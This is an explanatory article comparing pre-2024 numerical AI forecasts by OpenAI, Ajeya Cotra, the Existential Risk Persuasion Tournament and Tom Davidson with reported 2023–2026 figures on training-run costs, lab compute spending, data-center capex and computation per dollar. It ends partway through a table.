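# Quantitative AI forecasts made before 2024, compared with what happened from 2023 to 2026

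## The forecasts and how to score them

Between 2018 and 2023, several researchers and forecasting panels published numerical projections of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). They estimated how much money companies would spend on training AI systems, how much computation it would buy, how fast algorithms would improve, and when AI could do most of the mental work that people now do. These projections can be checked against what happened from 2023 to 2026. Most of the numbers come from four sources: an analysis of computing trends by the company OpenAI (2018), a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2020), a forecasting tournament with 169 participants (2022), and an economic model by Tom Davidson (2023).

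A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP its developers use to train it, which means adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) until it performs well. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Forecasters usually compare such quantities in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10²⁴ FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10²¹.

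Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, as researchers find more efficient methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, if developers use 100 times as many FLOP as in 2020, and their algorithms need a fifth as much computation as those of 2020, effective compute has risen 500-fold.

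### Who made the forecasts, and why

The earliest of the four, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), is a short study by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the largest AI training runs since 2012. Its main chart, headed *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, shows training compute doubling every 3.4 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, for a 300,000-fold rise over the whole period. Amodei and Hernandez chose compute because outsiders can count it, whereas data and new ideas are hard to track. They thought the trend could continue for several more years and urged work on safety and misuse in case it did. They gave no date for human-level AI.

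Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimated when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a large stake in AI safety. The foundation had wanted a report on when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. She labelled her report a work in progress and asked readers not to share its key charts on social media. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave her original forecast as a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

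The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments) and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive argument. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the institute wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether accuracy on short-run questions correlates with any particular view of long-run risk.

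The tournament had 172 questions and no single headline date. The closest is the superforecasters' median of 2060 for the arrival of "advanced AI". They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while the domain experts gave 9%. Some questions provided a second set of estimates for inputs to Cotra's model, including hardware prices, spending on training and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with hers.

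In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated how abruptly human-level AI would arrive. He measured this as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably put the AI to the task with less than a year of engineering and reorganization. His central estimate was about three years. The model forecasts AGI in 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. That date and Cotra's 2050 are not for quite the same event, since Davidson's is for AI that can do every cognitive task and Cotra's is for AI that transforms the world.

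### From four inputs to a probability for each year

Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating when a developer could afford a training run large enough to produce it. Her estimate uses four inputs: the training requirement (the computation needed with the algorithms of 2020), algorithmic progress, computation per dollar, and the most that anyone would spend on a single run.

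No one had trained such a model, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible with some finite amount of computation, and derived six candidate requirements, her "biological anchors". One anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32; after adjustments its median is about 10²⁸ FLOP. At the other end, the computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history comes to about 10⁴¹. Cotra put most weight, 65% in total, on three anchors that share a formula:

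training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs in one "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, which Cotra estimated from earlier machine-learning results. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change during training made the model better or worse. H may be one second for predicting the next word and years for learning to do scientific research. In a summary posted under Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the AI researcher Rohin Shah multiplied her median values and got about H × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra used whole probability distributions and centred her estimate on H × 10³⁰ FLOP. Raising H from one second to a billion seconds, about 32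 years, multiplies the computation required by a billion. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

She weighted the six anchors, kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low, and got a probability distribution covering more than 20 orders of magnitude. The remaining inputs determine how much of that range a developer can afford in a given year. The table shows the calculation for 2040, using rounded versions of her assumptions.

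| Input | Assumption | Result for 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on one training run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 years | about $180 billion |
| Computation per dollar | 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, doubling every 2.5 years | about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Algorithmic progress | computation needed halves every 2.5 years from 2020 | 256 times less computation needed |

Multiplying spending by computation per dollar gives a training run of about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP in 2040. Better algorithms make each operation as useful as 256 operations in 2020, so effective compute is about 10³³ FLOP. The probability for 2040 is the share of the requirement distribution below 10³³ FLOP. That range includes most of the anchor based on a human lifetime and almost none of the one based on evolution. Repeating the calculation for every year produces a curve. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing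 trends, reads it as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The curve flattens partly because Cotra assumed that hardware and algorithms eventually stop improving and that spending on a run cannot exceed 1% of the largest economy's output.

The curve gives the probability that someone could afford the training run. Missing data, regulation or unforeseen technical problems could delay transformative AI until after the run becomes affordable, and a cheaper route could bring it sooner. Cotra guessed that these effects roughly cancel around the middle of the curve, and rounded the model's median of 2052 to 2050. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she put most of her effort into the training requirement and relatively little into the other three inputs, which are the ones that a few years of data can check.

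### What Davidson added

In Cotra's model, hardware and algorithms improve at set rates, regardless of how useful AI systems are. Davidson instead used growth models from economics in which spending on research drives improvement, and assumed AI systems would do some of the research well before they could do all of it.

This creates a feedback loop, which Davidson described in a slide deck, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*. More capable AI automates more tasks, and the economic gains attract investment, which pays for larger training runs. Automated chip research makes computation cheaper, and automated software research improves algorithms. All of this raises effective compute, which makes AI more capable. Davidson also included a "wake-up", when major actors see AI's economic potential and investment accelerates. He guessed it would come around 2034,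 which Astral Codex Ten already described as far too conservative in 2023.

The time AI takes to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them depends on how many times more effective compute that requires (the effective compute gap) and how fast effective compute grows. In the slides, Davidson put the gap at roughly 3.5 orders of magnitude (the later write-up has a factor of 10,000, or four). Over the previous decade, the effective compute of the largest training runs had grown by about one order of magnitude a year: 0.5 from more spending, 0.1 from cheaper computation and 0.4 from better algorithms. He expected that while AI crossed the gap, the contribution from spending would fall to 0.3, but automated research would raise the contribution from cheaper computation to 0.2 and from better algorithms to 0.8. At the resulting 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, AI would cross a gap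 of 3.5 in a little under three years.

Tasks that AI still cannot do limit the feedback. Davidson estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed it up only about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. Full automation would have a much larger effect, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. In one of his examples, a developer who has just trained AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months can use a tenth of the same hardware to run 100 million copies as researchers, and they double the efficiency of AI software within about a month. Work may not divide well among so many copies, and the model includes a penalty for this.

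Davidson's full model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty minor ones. He gave each a range of values, drew from the ranges many times, and adjusted the results for what the model leaves out. His final estimate was a 25% chance that the interval from 20% to 100% lasts less than one year, a 50% chance that it lasts less than three, and an 80% chance that it lasts less than ten. He warned that further evidence could easily change these figures. He also noted that, among other limitations, the model ignores training data and assumes no delay between developing an AI and deploying it.

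### Levels, rates and ratios

Some of these forecasts are for a level, meaning the value of a quantity at one date, such as the cost of the largest training run in 2025. Others are for a growth rate, meaning the factor by which a quantity multiplies each year. The difference matters for scoring because errors in a growth rate compound from year to year.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which relies on John Crox's review of Davidson's model and on data from Epoch AI, puts the annual growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected at 3.6 times and the actual growth at 10.7 times. After one year, such a forecast is too low by a factor of three. After five years, the expected increase is 3.6⁵, or about 600-fold, and the actual increase is 10.7⁵, or about 140,000-fold. The forecast is then too low by a factor of about 230, even though the only mistake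 was the original growth rate. The error looks smaller when measured in time, since the growth expected over five years took about two years and eight months.

Errors in a forecast's level and rate can also cancel out in a given year. A forecast that starts too high and climbs too slowly will eventually cross the true path, and it will look perfect to anyone who checks only the year when that happens. A forecast that gives both a level and a rate therefore needs to be checked on both.

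For quantities that grow multiplicatively, the natural measure of a forecast's error is the ratio of outcome to forecast. By this measure, forecasting $1 million when the outcome is $4 million is as bad as forecasting $1 billion when the outcome is $4 billion. Forecasts that are four times too high and four times too low are also equally far off in orders of magnitude. Ratios do not suit test scores, because scores cannot exceed 100%. For test scores, the probability that forecasters gave to the actual result is more informative.

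It also helps to compare forecasts with simple rules that require no insight. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, along with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. It found that individual participants failed to beat either rule. The group's median did better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat trend extrapolation. This is partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where a mechanical rule is hard to beat. AI changed quickly in these years, so the result applies only loosely to the AI questions.

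### Uncertainty in the outcome and in the forecast

Many of the "observed" values are estimates too. Amodei and Hernandez at OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. When a published paper gave enough detail, they counted the arithmetic operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. For AlexNet the two methods agree closely, giving 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. But they aimed only to be within a factor of two or three of the true value, so a forecast of training compute that differs from their estimate by less than that may still be correct.

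Estimates of this kind also change after publication. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), written the day after OpenAI's post appeared, quotes a doubling time of 3.5 months, where OpenAI's page now has 3.4. That change is trivial, but a later revision was significant. Epoch AI concluded in 2022 that OpenAI had overstated the growth of computation, and that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published it. Forecasts that relied on the original figure were therefore based on faulty data.

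A median means little without the spread around it. The tournament's participants gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for numerical questions, so if their ranges were well calibrated, about one outcome in ten should fall outside. One such outcome is weak evidence against them. Several in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as the same number of independent misses, since people who underestimate spending will probably underestimate training compute for the same reason. Cotra gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving by 2030. Events with that probability happen about one time in twelve, so its arrival in 2029 would count against her distribution without refuting it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky valued the method for the limits it sets on plausible dates. On that reading, Cotra's median of 2050 matters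 less than whether she gave early dates enough weight.

Her individual inputs are harder to judge in this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who later worked at Apollo Research, objected that the model uses single values for the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms, rather than probability distributions, which makes its results overconfident. Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions alongside her best guess. They show which values she thought defensible, but she gave them no probabilities, so these inputs have to be judged mainly by the ratio of the outcome to her best guess.

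### Wrong numbers and wrong models

A forecast can be wrong because of a parameter error, which is a wrong value for a quantity the model contains, or a structural error, which is a missing quantity or a wrong relation between quantities. Suppose a driver has 300 kilometres to go, expects to average 100 kilometres an hour, and so predicts a three-hour trip. If heavy traffic lowers the average to 75, the trip takes four hours. This is a parameter error, because the formula, distance divided by speed, was sound but the speed was wrong. If the road is clear but the route includes an hour-long ferry crossing, the trip also takes four hours, but the error is structural because the formula omits the crossing.

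The size of the miss does not distinguish the two, since the driver is an hour late either way. A successful correction does not distinguish them either. After the ferry trip, the driver could set the speed to 75 kilometres per hour and reproduce the four hours exactly. But on a 600-kilometre journey with the same ferry, the adjusted formula would predict eight hours, and the journey would take seven.

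OpenAI's 2018 trend line has a gap of this kind because it includes a doubling time but no budget. Two months after it appeared, Ryan Carey objected in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that experiments growing so fast would soon become unaffordable. Amodei and Hernandez had themselves named cost as an eventual limit, but they didn't include it in the line. A longer doubling time would make the line fit better for a few years but still wouldn't show when growth must slow.

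One can test a larger model directly by replacing the forecaster's inputs with the observed values and running it again. Any error that remains is structural. This test can understate the structural error, however, because an observed growth rate may result from a mechanism the model lacks. If investors spend more on training because AI products have begun to earn money, entering a higher spending rate in Cotra's spreadsheet corrects the number but hides the missing link between earnings and spending, which Davidson's model includes.

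## Spending on training runs and data centers

Cotra forecast the most that anyone would spend on a single training run, counting only the cost of computation, in 2020 dollars. Her dates refer to when a developer completes a run of a given cost, even if no one outside the company knows about it.

### Cotra's path from $20 million to $100 billion

Cotra thought it quite likely that someone would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. For 2025, her best guess was $1 billion and her conservative guess was $300 million. After that, she expected spending to double about every two years and reach roughly $100 billion in 2040.

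She forecast spending up to 2025 by extending recent growth. She started from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, which cost about $1 million to train at the prices she assumed. She guessed that the largest unreleased model, perhaps one behind Google Translate, had already cost two to eight times as much. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her reasoning that a $1 billion run by 2025 would require spending to double about every six months, which fitted what she knew of the recent pace and of Google's resources. Starting from AlphaStar's $1 million, ten doublings in five years give about $1 billion. She also thought that several companies were excited enough about deep learning to fund runs of a few hundred million dollars based on promising research, before the models earned much.

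For the years after 2025, Cotra estimated how much a company could raise if it had already spent $1 billion on a training run and now saw a real prospect of building transformative AI. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. The market value of such companies was about ten times their cash, and Cotra guessed that one of them could borrow 10–50% of that value, or another $100–500 billion. So by 2040 a company might put hundreds of billions of dollars into a single project. Salaries, data and smaller experiments would make the whole project cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for the final run, which left about $100 billion for the run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes a doubling every 2.3 years. She rounded this to two years, so the model's figure for 2040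 is nearer $180 billion.

Cotra based her spending ceiling on government megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's American output, spread over five years, and the Apollo program about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. She set the ceiling for a single training run at 1% of output. Once spending reached that level, she expected it to grow with the economy, at about 3% a year.

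In August 2022, Ajeya Cotra published an update that moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. But a $1 billion training run by 2025 now seemed to her "a little less likely", after technology companies had lost much of their market value that year.

### Why the superforecasters expected $35 million

In the persuasion tournament, just over 30 superforecasters predicted how much a developer would spend on computation for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Their median for 2024 was $35 million, and their 95th percentile was about $70 million. Their median for 2050 was about $300 million, which is Cotra's conservative figure for 2025. The two medians imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years.

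According to the tournament teams' summaries of their arguments, most forecasters estimated what the largest training runs cost at the time and applied a modest multiplier. One team observed that costs had stayed at about $10 million for years, and put AlphaZero (DeepMind's 2017 game-playing program) in the same range as PaLM (Google's 2022 language model). Another team checked the trend that OpenAI had published in 2018. The largest experiment of 2021 would have needed to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on that trend, but GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had cost only $4.6 million.

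Forecasters also gave reasons to expect low spending in the years ahead. Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team thought funding might become harder to get. DeepMind had recently found that language models needed much more training text than developers had been using, so several teams expected a shortage of text to keep models small and training cheap. Some suspected that companies had been spending for prestige and would soon cut back. A minority expected higher spending because rich companies with strong incentives to develop AI products were competing with each other.

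This disagreement greatly affects forecasts of transformative AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model and kept her training requirement, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Spending growth after 2025 caused more of that shift than any other input.

### What the largest runs have cost

Developers seldom publish the cost of a training run, so nearly all the figures are outside estimates, and they depend on the accounting method. The amortized cost is the cost of electricity plus a share of the hardware's price, in proportion to how much of its working life the run uses. Another method uses the price of renting the same chips from a cloud company. Both give far less than the price of buying the chips, which the developer keeps using after the run.

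Cotra and the tournament both forecast the cost of computation alone, so their forecasts have to be compared with figures that exclude staff. Epoch AI estimated the full cost of developing several leading models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, counting experiments and research staff. Staff made up 29–49% of the total, hardware 47–67%, and energy 2–6%.

The final training run cost about $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra by the amortized method. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in 2023, and Google announced Gemini Ultra at the end of 2023. Epoch AI used rental prices for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024 and released in early 2025. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give just under $400 million. The three low values give about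 $130 million and the three high values about $1.2 billion, but all three are unlikely to be off in the same direction.

Epoch AI has a firmer estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It calculated the cost by both methods, and each gave a median of about $490 million.

There is little evidence for 2026 because the leading companies have published few details of recent models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. That run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023 dollars, or about $400 million, so the database holds no run clearly more expensive than Grok 4. A developer may well have completed one without outsiders having enough information to estimate its cost.

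| Deadline | Forecast | Costliest run with an estimate | Forecast against estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2020 | Cotra: $20 million | GPT-3, $4.6 million | about 4 times too high |
| End of 2021 | Cotra: $80 million | about $10 million | about 8 times too high |
| End of 2024 | Superforecasters: $35 million | GPT-4.5, about $400 million | about 11 times too low |
| 2025 | Cotra: $1 billion | Grok 4, about $490 million | about 2 times too high |

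Cotra's figure for 2025 is the most accurate of the four. Her forecast was in 2020 dollars, and prices rose by about a quarter between 2020 and 2025. Grok 4 therefore cost about $400 million in 2020 dollars, which makes her forecast 2.5 times too high. Epoch AI found that the amortized cost of leading runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At that pace, her forecast was about a year early. Epoch AI extrapolated that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

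Her figures for 2020 and 2021 look worse, though she was forecasting all training runs and the table includes only publicly known ones. Her $20 million for 2020 may have been right if some company had an unreleased model that cost several times as much as GPT-3. Her $80 million for 2021 is harder to defend, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 a year later for only half as much. Her forecasts seem to have started too high and then risen at about the right rate. They rise 50-fold from the end of 2020 to 2025, while the estimates in the table rise about 100-fold, which is why her error shrank.

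The superforecasters did much worse, although they made their forecasts two years later and for an earlier date. GPT-4.5 cost more than five times their 95th percentile. Even GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in the year of the tournament, cost slightly more than their median for 2024. The forecasters had no way of knowing its cost when they stopped updating on 31 October 2022, since OpenAI did not announce the model until March 2023. But the question covered unreleased models, and they did not mention in their summaries that the largest run might be one they had not heard of.

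They were right about much of the recent past. Known training costs had been flat, companies were cutting budgets, and the 2018 trend had not held. Their mistake was to replace a trend that was too steep with almost no trend. Multiplying GPT-3's $4.6 million cost by 2.4 each year would have given a forecast of about $150 million for 2024, which is too low by less than a factor of three. Epoch AI calculated that rate only later, from data that include GPT-4, so the simple rule looks somewhat better here than it would have at the time. Even so, extending a moderate trend would have been far more accurate than adjusting the latest known cost.

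### The rest of a laboratory's compute bill

The final training run is a small part of what a laboratory spends on computation. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports based on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, the company spent $3 billion on computation for training, $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models, mostly for users) and $1 billion on computation for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so estimated that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research computation in 2024. Training and research together, or research and development (R&D), then come to $5 billion, and inference brings the total to nearly $7 billion.

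Epoch AI calculated that only about $500 million of the $5 billion, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and other work. GPT-4.5's final run accounted for most of the $500 million, but only about 6% of the year's total compute spending.

These figures are approximate, partly because the documents date from September 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter. The inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. The result also depends on the two-year assumption, though without it the final runs would still be only about an eighth of R&D computation. Stock-market filings by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also show final runs as a minority of R&D computation.

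Cotra's estimate for 2040 allowed for these costs by assuming that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, including salaries. In 2024, OpenAI spent about 12 times as much on R&D computation as on the GPT-4.5 run, before salaries. That ratio is at or beyond the top of her range, though the comparison is a little unfair to her because OpenAI was working on several models that year and she was describing a single project. The ratio then rose further. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less computation for the final run of GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025, than for GPT-4.5, while its spending on R&D computation grew from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. OpenAI was getting better results from a later stage of training, and it didn't want to fall behind competitors by taking the time to scale that stage up further.

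Cotra's model uses the cost of a training run to estimate what a developer could afford, and by that standard her forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was, if anything, too low. OpenAI spent enough on R&D computation in 2024 to pay for five such runs, so the money was available for a single enormous run if one had looked likely to produce transformative AI. No developer is known to have paid for a $1 billion run by 2025, apparently because developers thought they would learn more by spreading the money over many experiments.

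Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. It also cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, which is 50 times the cost of the single training run Cotra forecast for 2025.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started smaller and has grown faster. It spent $433 million on computation and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its 2026 IPO prospectus gives a partial breakdown. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that these costs came to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates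 that at most 27% went on serving paying customers, down from 44%. At least $5.9 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The split is approximate because Anthropic treats its chips as one pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

The same filing lists contracts for future capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest would cost Anthropic an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver all the capacity. In Cotra's path, 2040 is the first year a company spends that much on computation for a single training run.

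### Building the data centers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computation, so other companies have to buy the chips and build the data centers. Much of this is done by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years, quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 and early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives $140.6 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and projects more than $1 trillion for 2027.

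Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put the hyperscalers' expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. After the first-quarter results, the Financial Times put the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, compared with $410 billion in 2025. Epoch AI describes growth as fairly steady at 70% a year, which implies about $240 billion in 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
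| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costliest run with an estimate | about $0.4 billion | about $0.5 billion | none clearly higher by July |
| OpenAI's whole compute bill | about $7 billion | $16 billion | $50 billion planned |
| Capex of the four largest companies | about $240 billion | $410 billion | about $725 billion planned |

The rows can't be added together. A hyperscaler pays for a data center up front and recovers the money over years through rent, so part of OpenAI's bill repays capex already counted in the bottom row. Besides AI chips, capex pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios. Much of the AI capacity is used for purposes other than leading-edge models, such as choosing what people see on Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025.

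Even with generous allowances for all this, the industry's spending is hundreds of times the cost of the largest run. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build, which is about the cost of 38 of the training runs that Cotra expected for 2025.

The accuracy of the spending forecasts therefore depends on the kind of spending. Cotra's forecast for the largest run was right to within a factor of two or three, while the superforecasters' was wrong by a factor of eleven. For a laboratory's whole budget, Cotra estimated only that it would be 2 to 10 times the cost of the run. Her $1 billion run therefore implies a project of $2–10 billion in 2025, a range that includes OpenAI's projected $9 billion of spending on R&D computation that year. The match is partly luck, since she overestimated the cost of the run and underestimated the ratio. Neither Cotra's model,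 which has one line for spending, nor the tournament, whose question was about one experiment, forecast the industry's capital spending.

In its 2026 review of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, Astral Codex Ten defines willingness to spend as the money that companies put into AI, in the form of chips and data centers. Cotra instead forecast the cost of computation for one training run. The growth rate of one can't be used to estimate the growth rate of the other, because they can move in opposite directions. In 2025, OpenAI's budget rose while its flagship training run shrank.

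Total AI capital spending was heading for an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of American output, according to Epoch AI. That is three times the limit Cotra set for a single training run, and in one year it comes close to the share of output that the Apollo program took over its four peak years. Her limit remains untested, because 1% of American output is more than $300 billion and the largest known run cost less than a five-hundredth of that. But she chose the megaprojects as examples of the most a country might devote to one technology, and private companies have together reached that scale without a government program or any single project as large as she imagined.

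She expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, and she may yet be right. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the five largest hyperscalers were on track to spend more on capex in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so further growth would depend increasingly on borrowing and outside investors. For a few years, the leading laboratories can keep increasing their computation faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI calculates that once that share can't rise much further, quadrupling their computation each year would require capex to more than double annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. It considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

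## Computation per dollar and the size of training runs

The size of a training run depends on how much a developer spends and how much computation each dollar buys:

training compute = spending × FLOP per dollar

For a developer that rents chips, FLOP per dollar depends on the rent, the chip's peak speed, and its utilization, which is the share of that speed that goes into useful work. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At 40% utilization it performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP an hour, so at $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

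Peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Developers have mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit ones. Precision also affects how quickly prices seem to fall. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that a tenfold fall would take 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and 5 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step. At those rates, computation per dollar doubles every 5, 3 and 1.5 years.

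A longer training run lets a developer do more computation with the same chips, but it doesn't change FLOP per dollar if the developer pays by the hour, because the cost rises in proportion. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 A100s, the chip before the H100, with a combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. At one-third utilization, those chips would take about 96 days to perform GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

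### Forecasts for 2024 and 2025

Cotra's 2020 report started from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. She assumed that a developer would rent a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2018, for about $1 an hour and use a third of its peak speed. With a doubling every 2.5 years, a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025.

The 2.5-year figure was a compromise between two trends. Progress had slowed from 2008 to 2018, which she took as a likely sign of diminishing returns in chip manufacturing, but the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through changes in technology. She also expected a one-time sixfold gain from specializing chips for deep learning. At least half the cost of a GPU went on moving data, and designs that moved less data could cut total costs by a factor of three. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could give another factor of two.

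Cotra, quoted in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, thought these hardware forecasts were the most likely of all her numerical estimates to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objected that she was too optimistic in expecting prices to halve every 2.5 years for another 50 years.

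In her 2022 update, Cotra concluded that her starting value for computation per dollar had been nearly ten times too low. Nvidia had released the A100 just after her report, and it gave two to three times as much computation per dollar as the V100. The rental price she had used was two to three times what large companies paid. Utilization had risen from a third to about a half. Together, these three corrections gave a factor of 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). She kept the doubling time of 2.5 years, so her forecast for 2025 rose to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

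Participants in the persuasion tournament forecast the lowest retail price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor. Converted into Cotra's units, the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90% range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling every 4.1 years. They cited physical limits, the slowing of Moore's law (the long trend toward denser chips) and a possible war over Taiwan, and gave less weight than Cotra to new technologies such as optical computing.

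Many of them also started from old data. In one team, five of the eight forecasters used faulty figures, and many relied on an outdated Wikipedia article that didn't include the H100. Some therefore predicted future prices that were worse than those already available.

Neither doubling time was unusual. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* lists earlier estimates of how long computing speed per dollar takes to double, including 2.3 years and 4.4 years.

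### Two checks with opposite results

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute compared these forecasts with new data and found both already wrong. Epoch AI estimated at the time that the best GPU gave about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which was above Cotra's revised forecast for 2025 and far outside the superforecasters' range for 2024. Because the estimate was expected only to rise, the institute concluded that Cotra's forecast would necessarily be more accurate.

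Completed training runs give the opposite result. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million to train Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. By that measure, Cotra's revised forecast was nearly four times too high and the superforecasters' was slightly too low.

The difference comes from how one counts the cost. The table shows four ways of calculating computation per dollar, assuming that an H100 costs $30,000 and lasts four years. All four use 16-bit arithmetic and exclude the cost of servers and electricity, except where the rental price covers it.

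| Method | FLOP per dollar | Cotra's 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | Superforecasters' 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase price, four years at peak speed | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | slightly too low | 6 times too low |
| Purchase price, four years at 40% utilization | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 times too high | 2.4 times too low |
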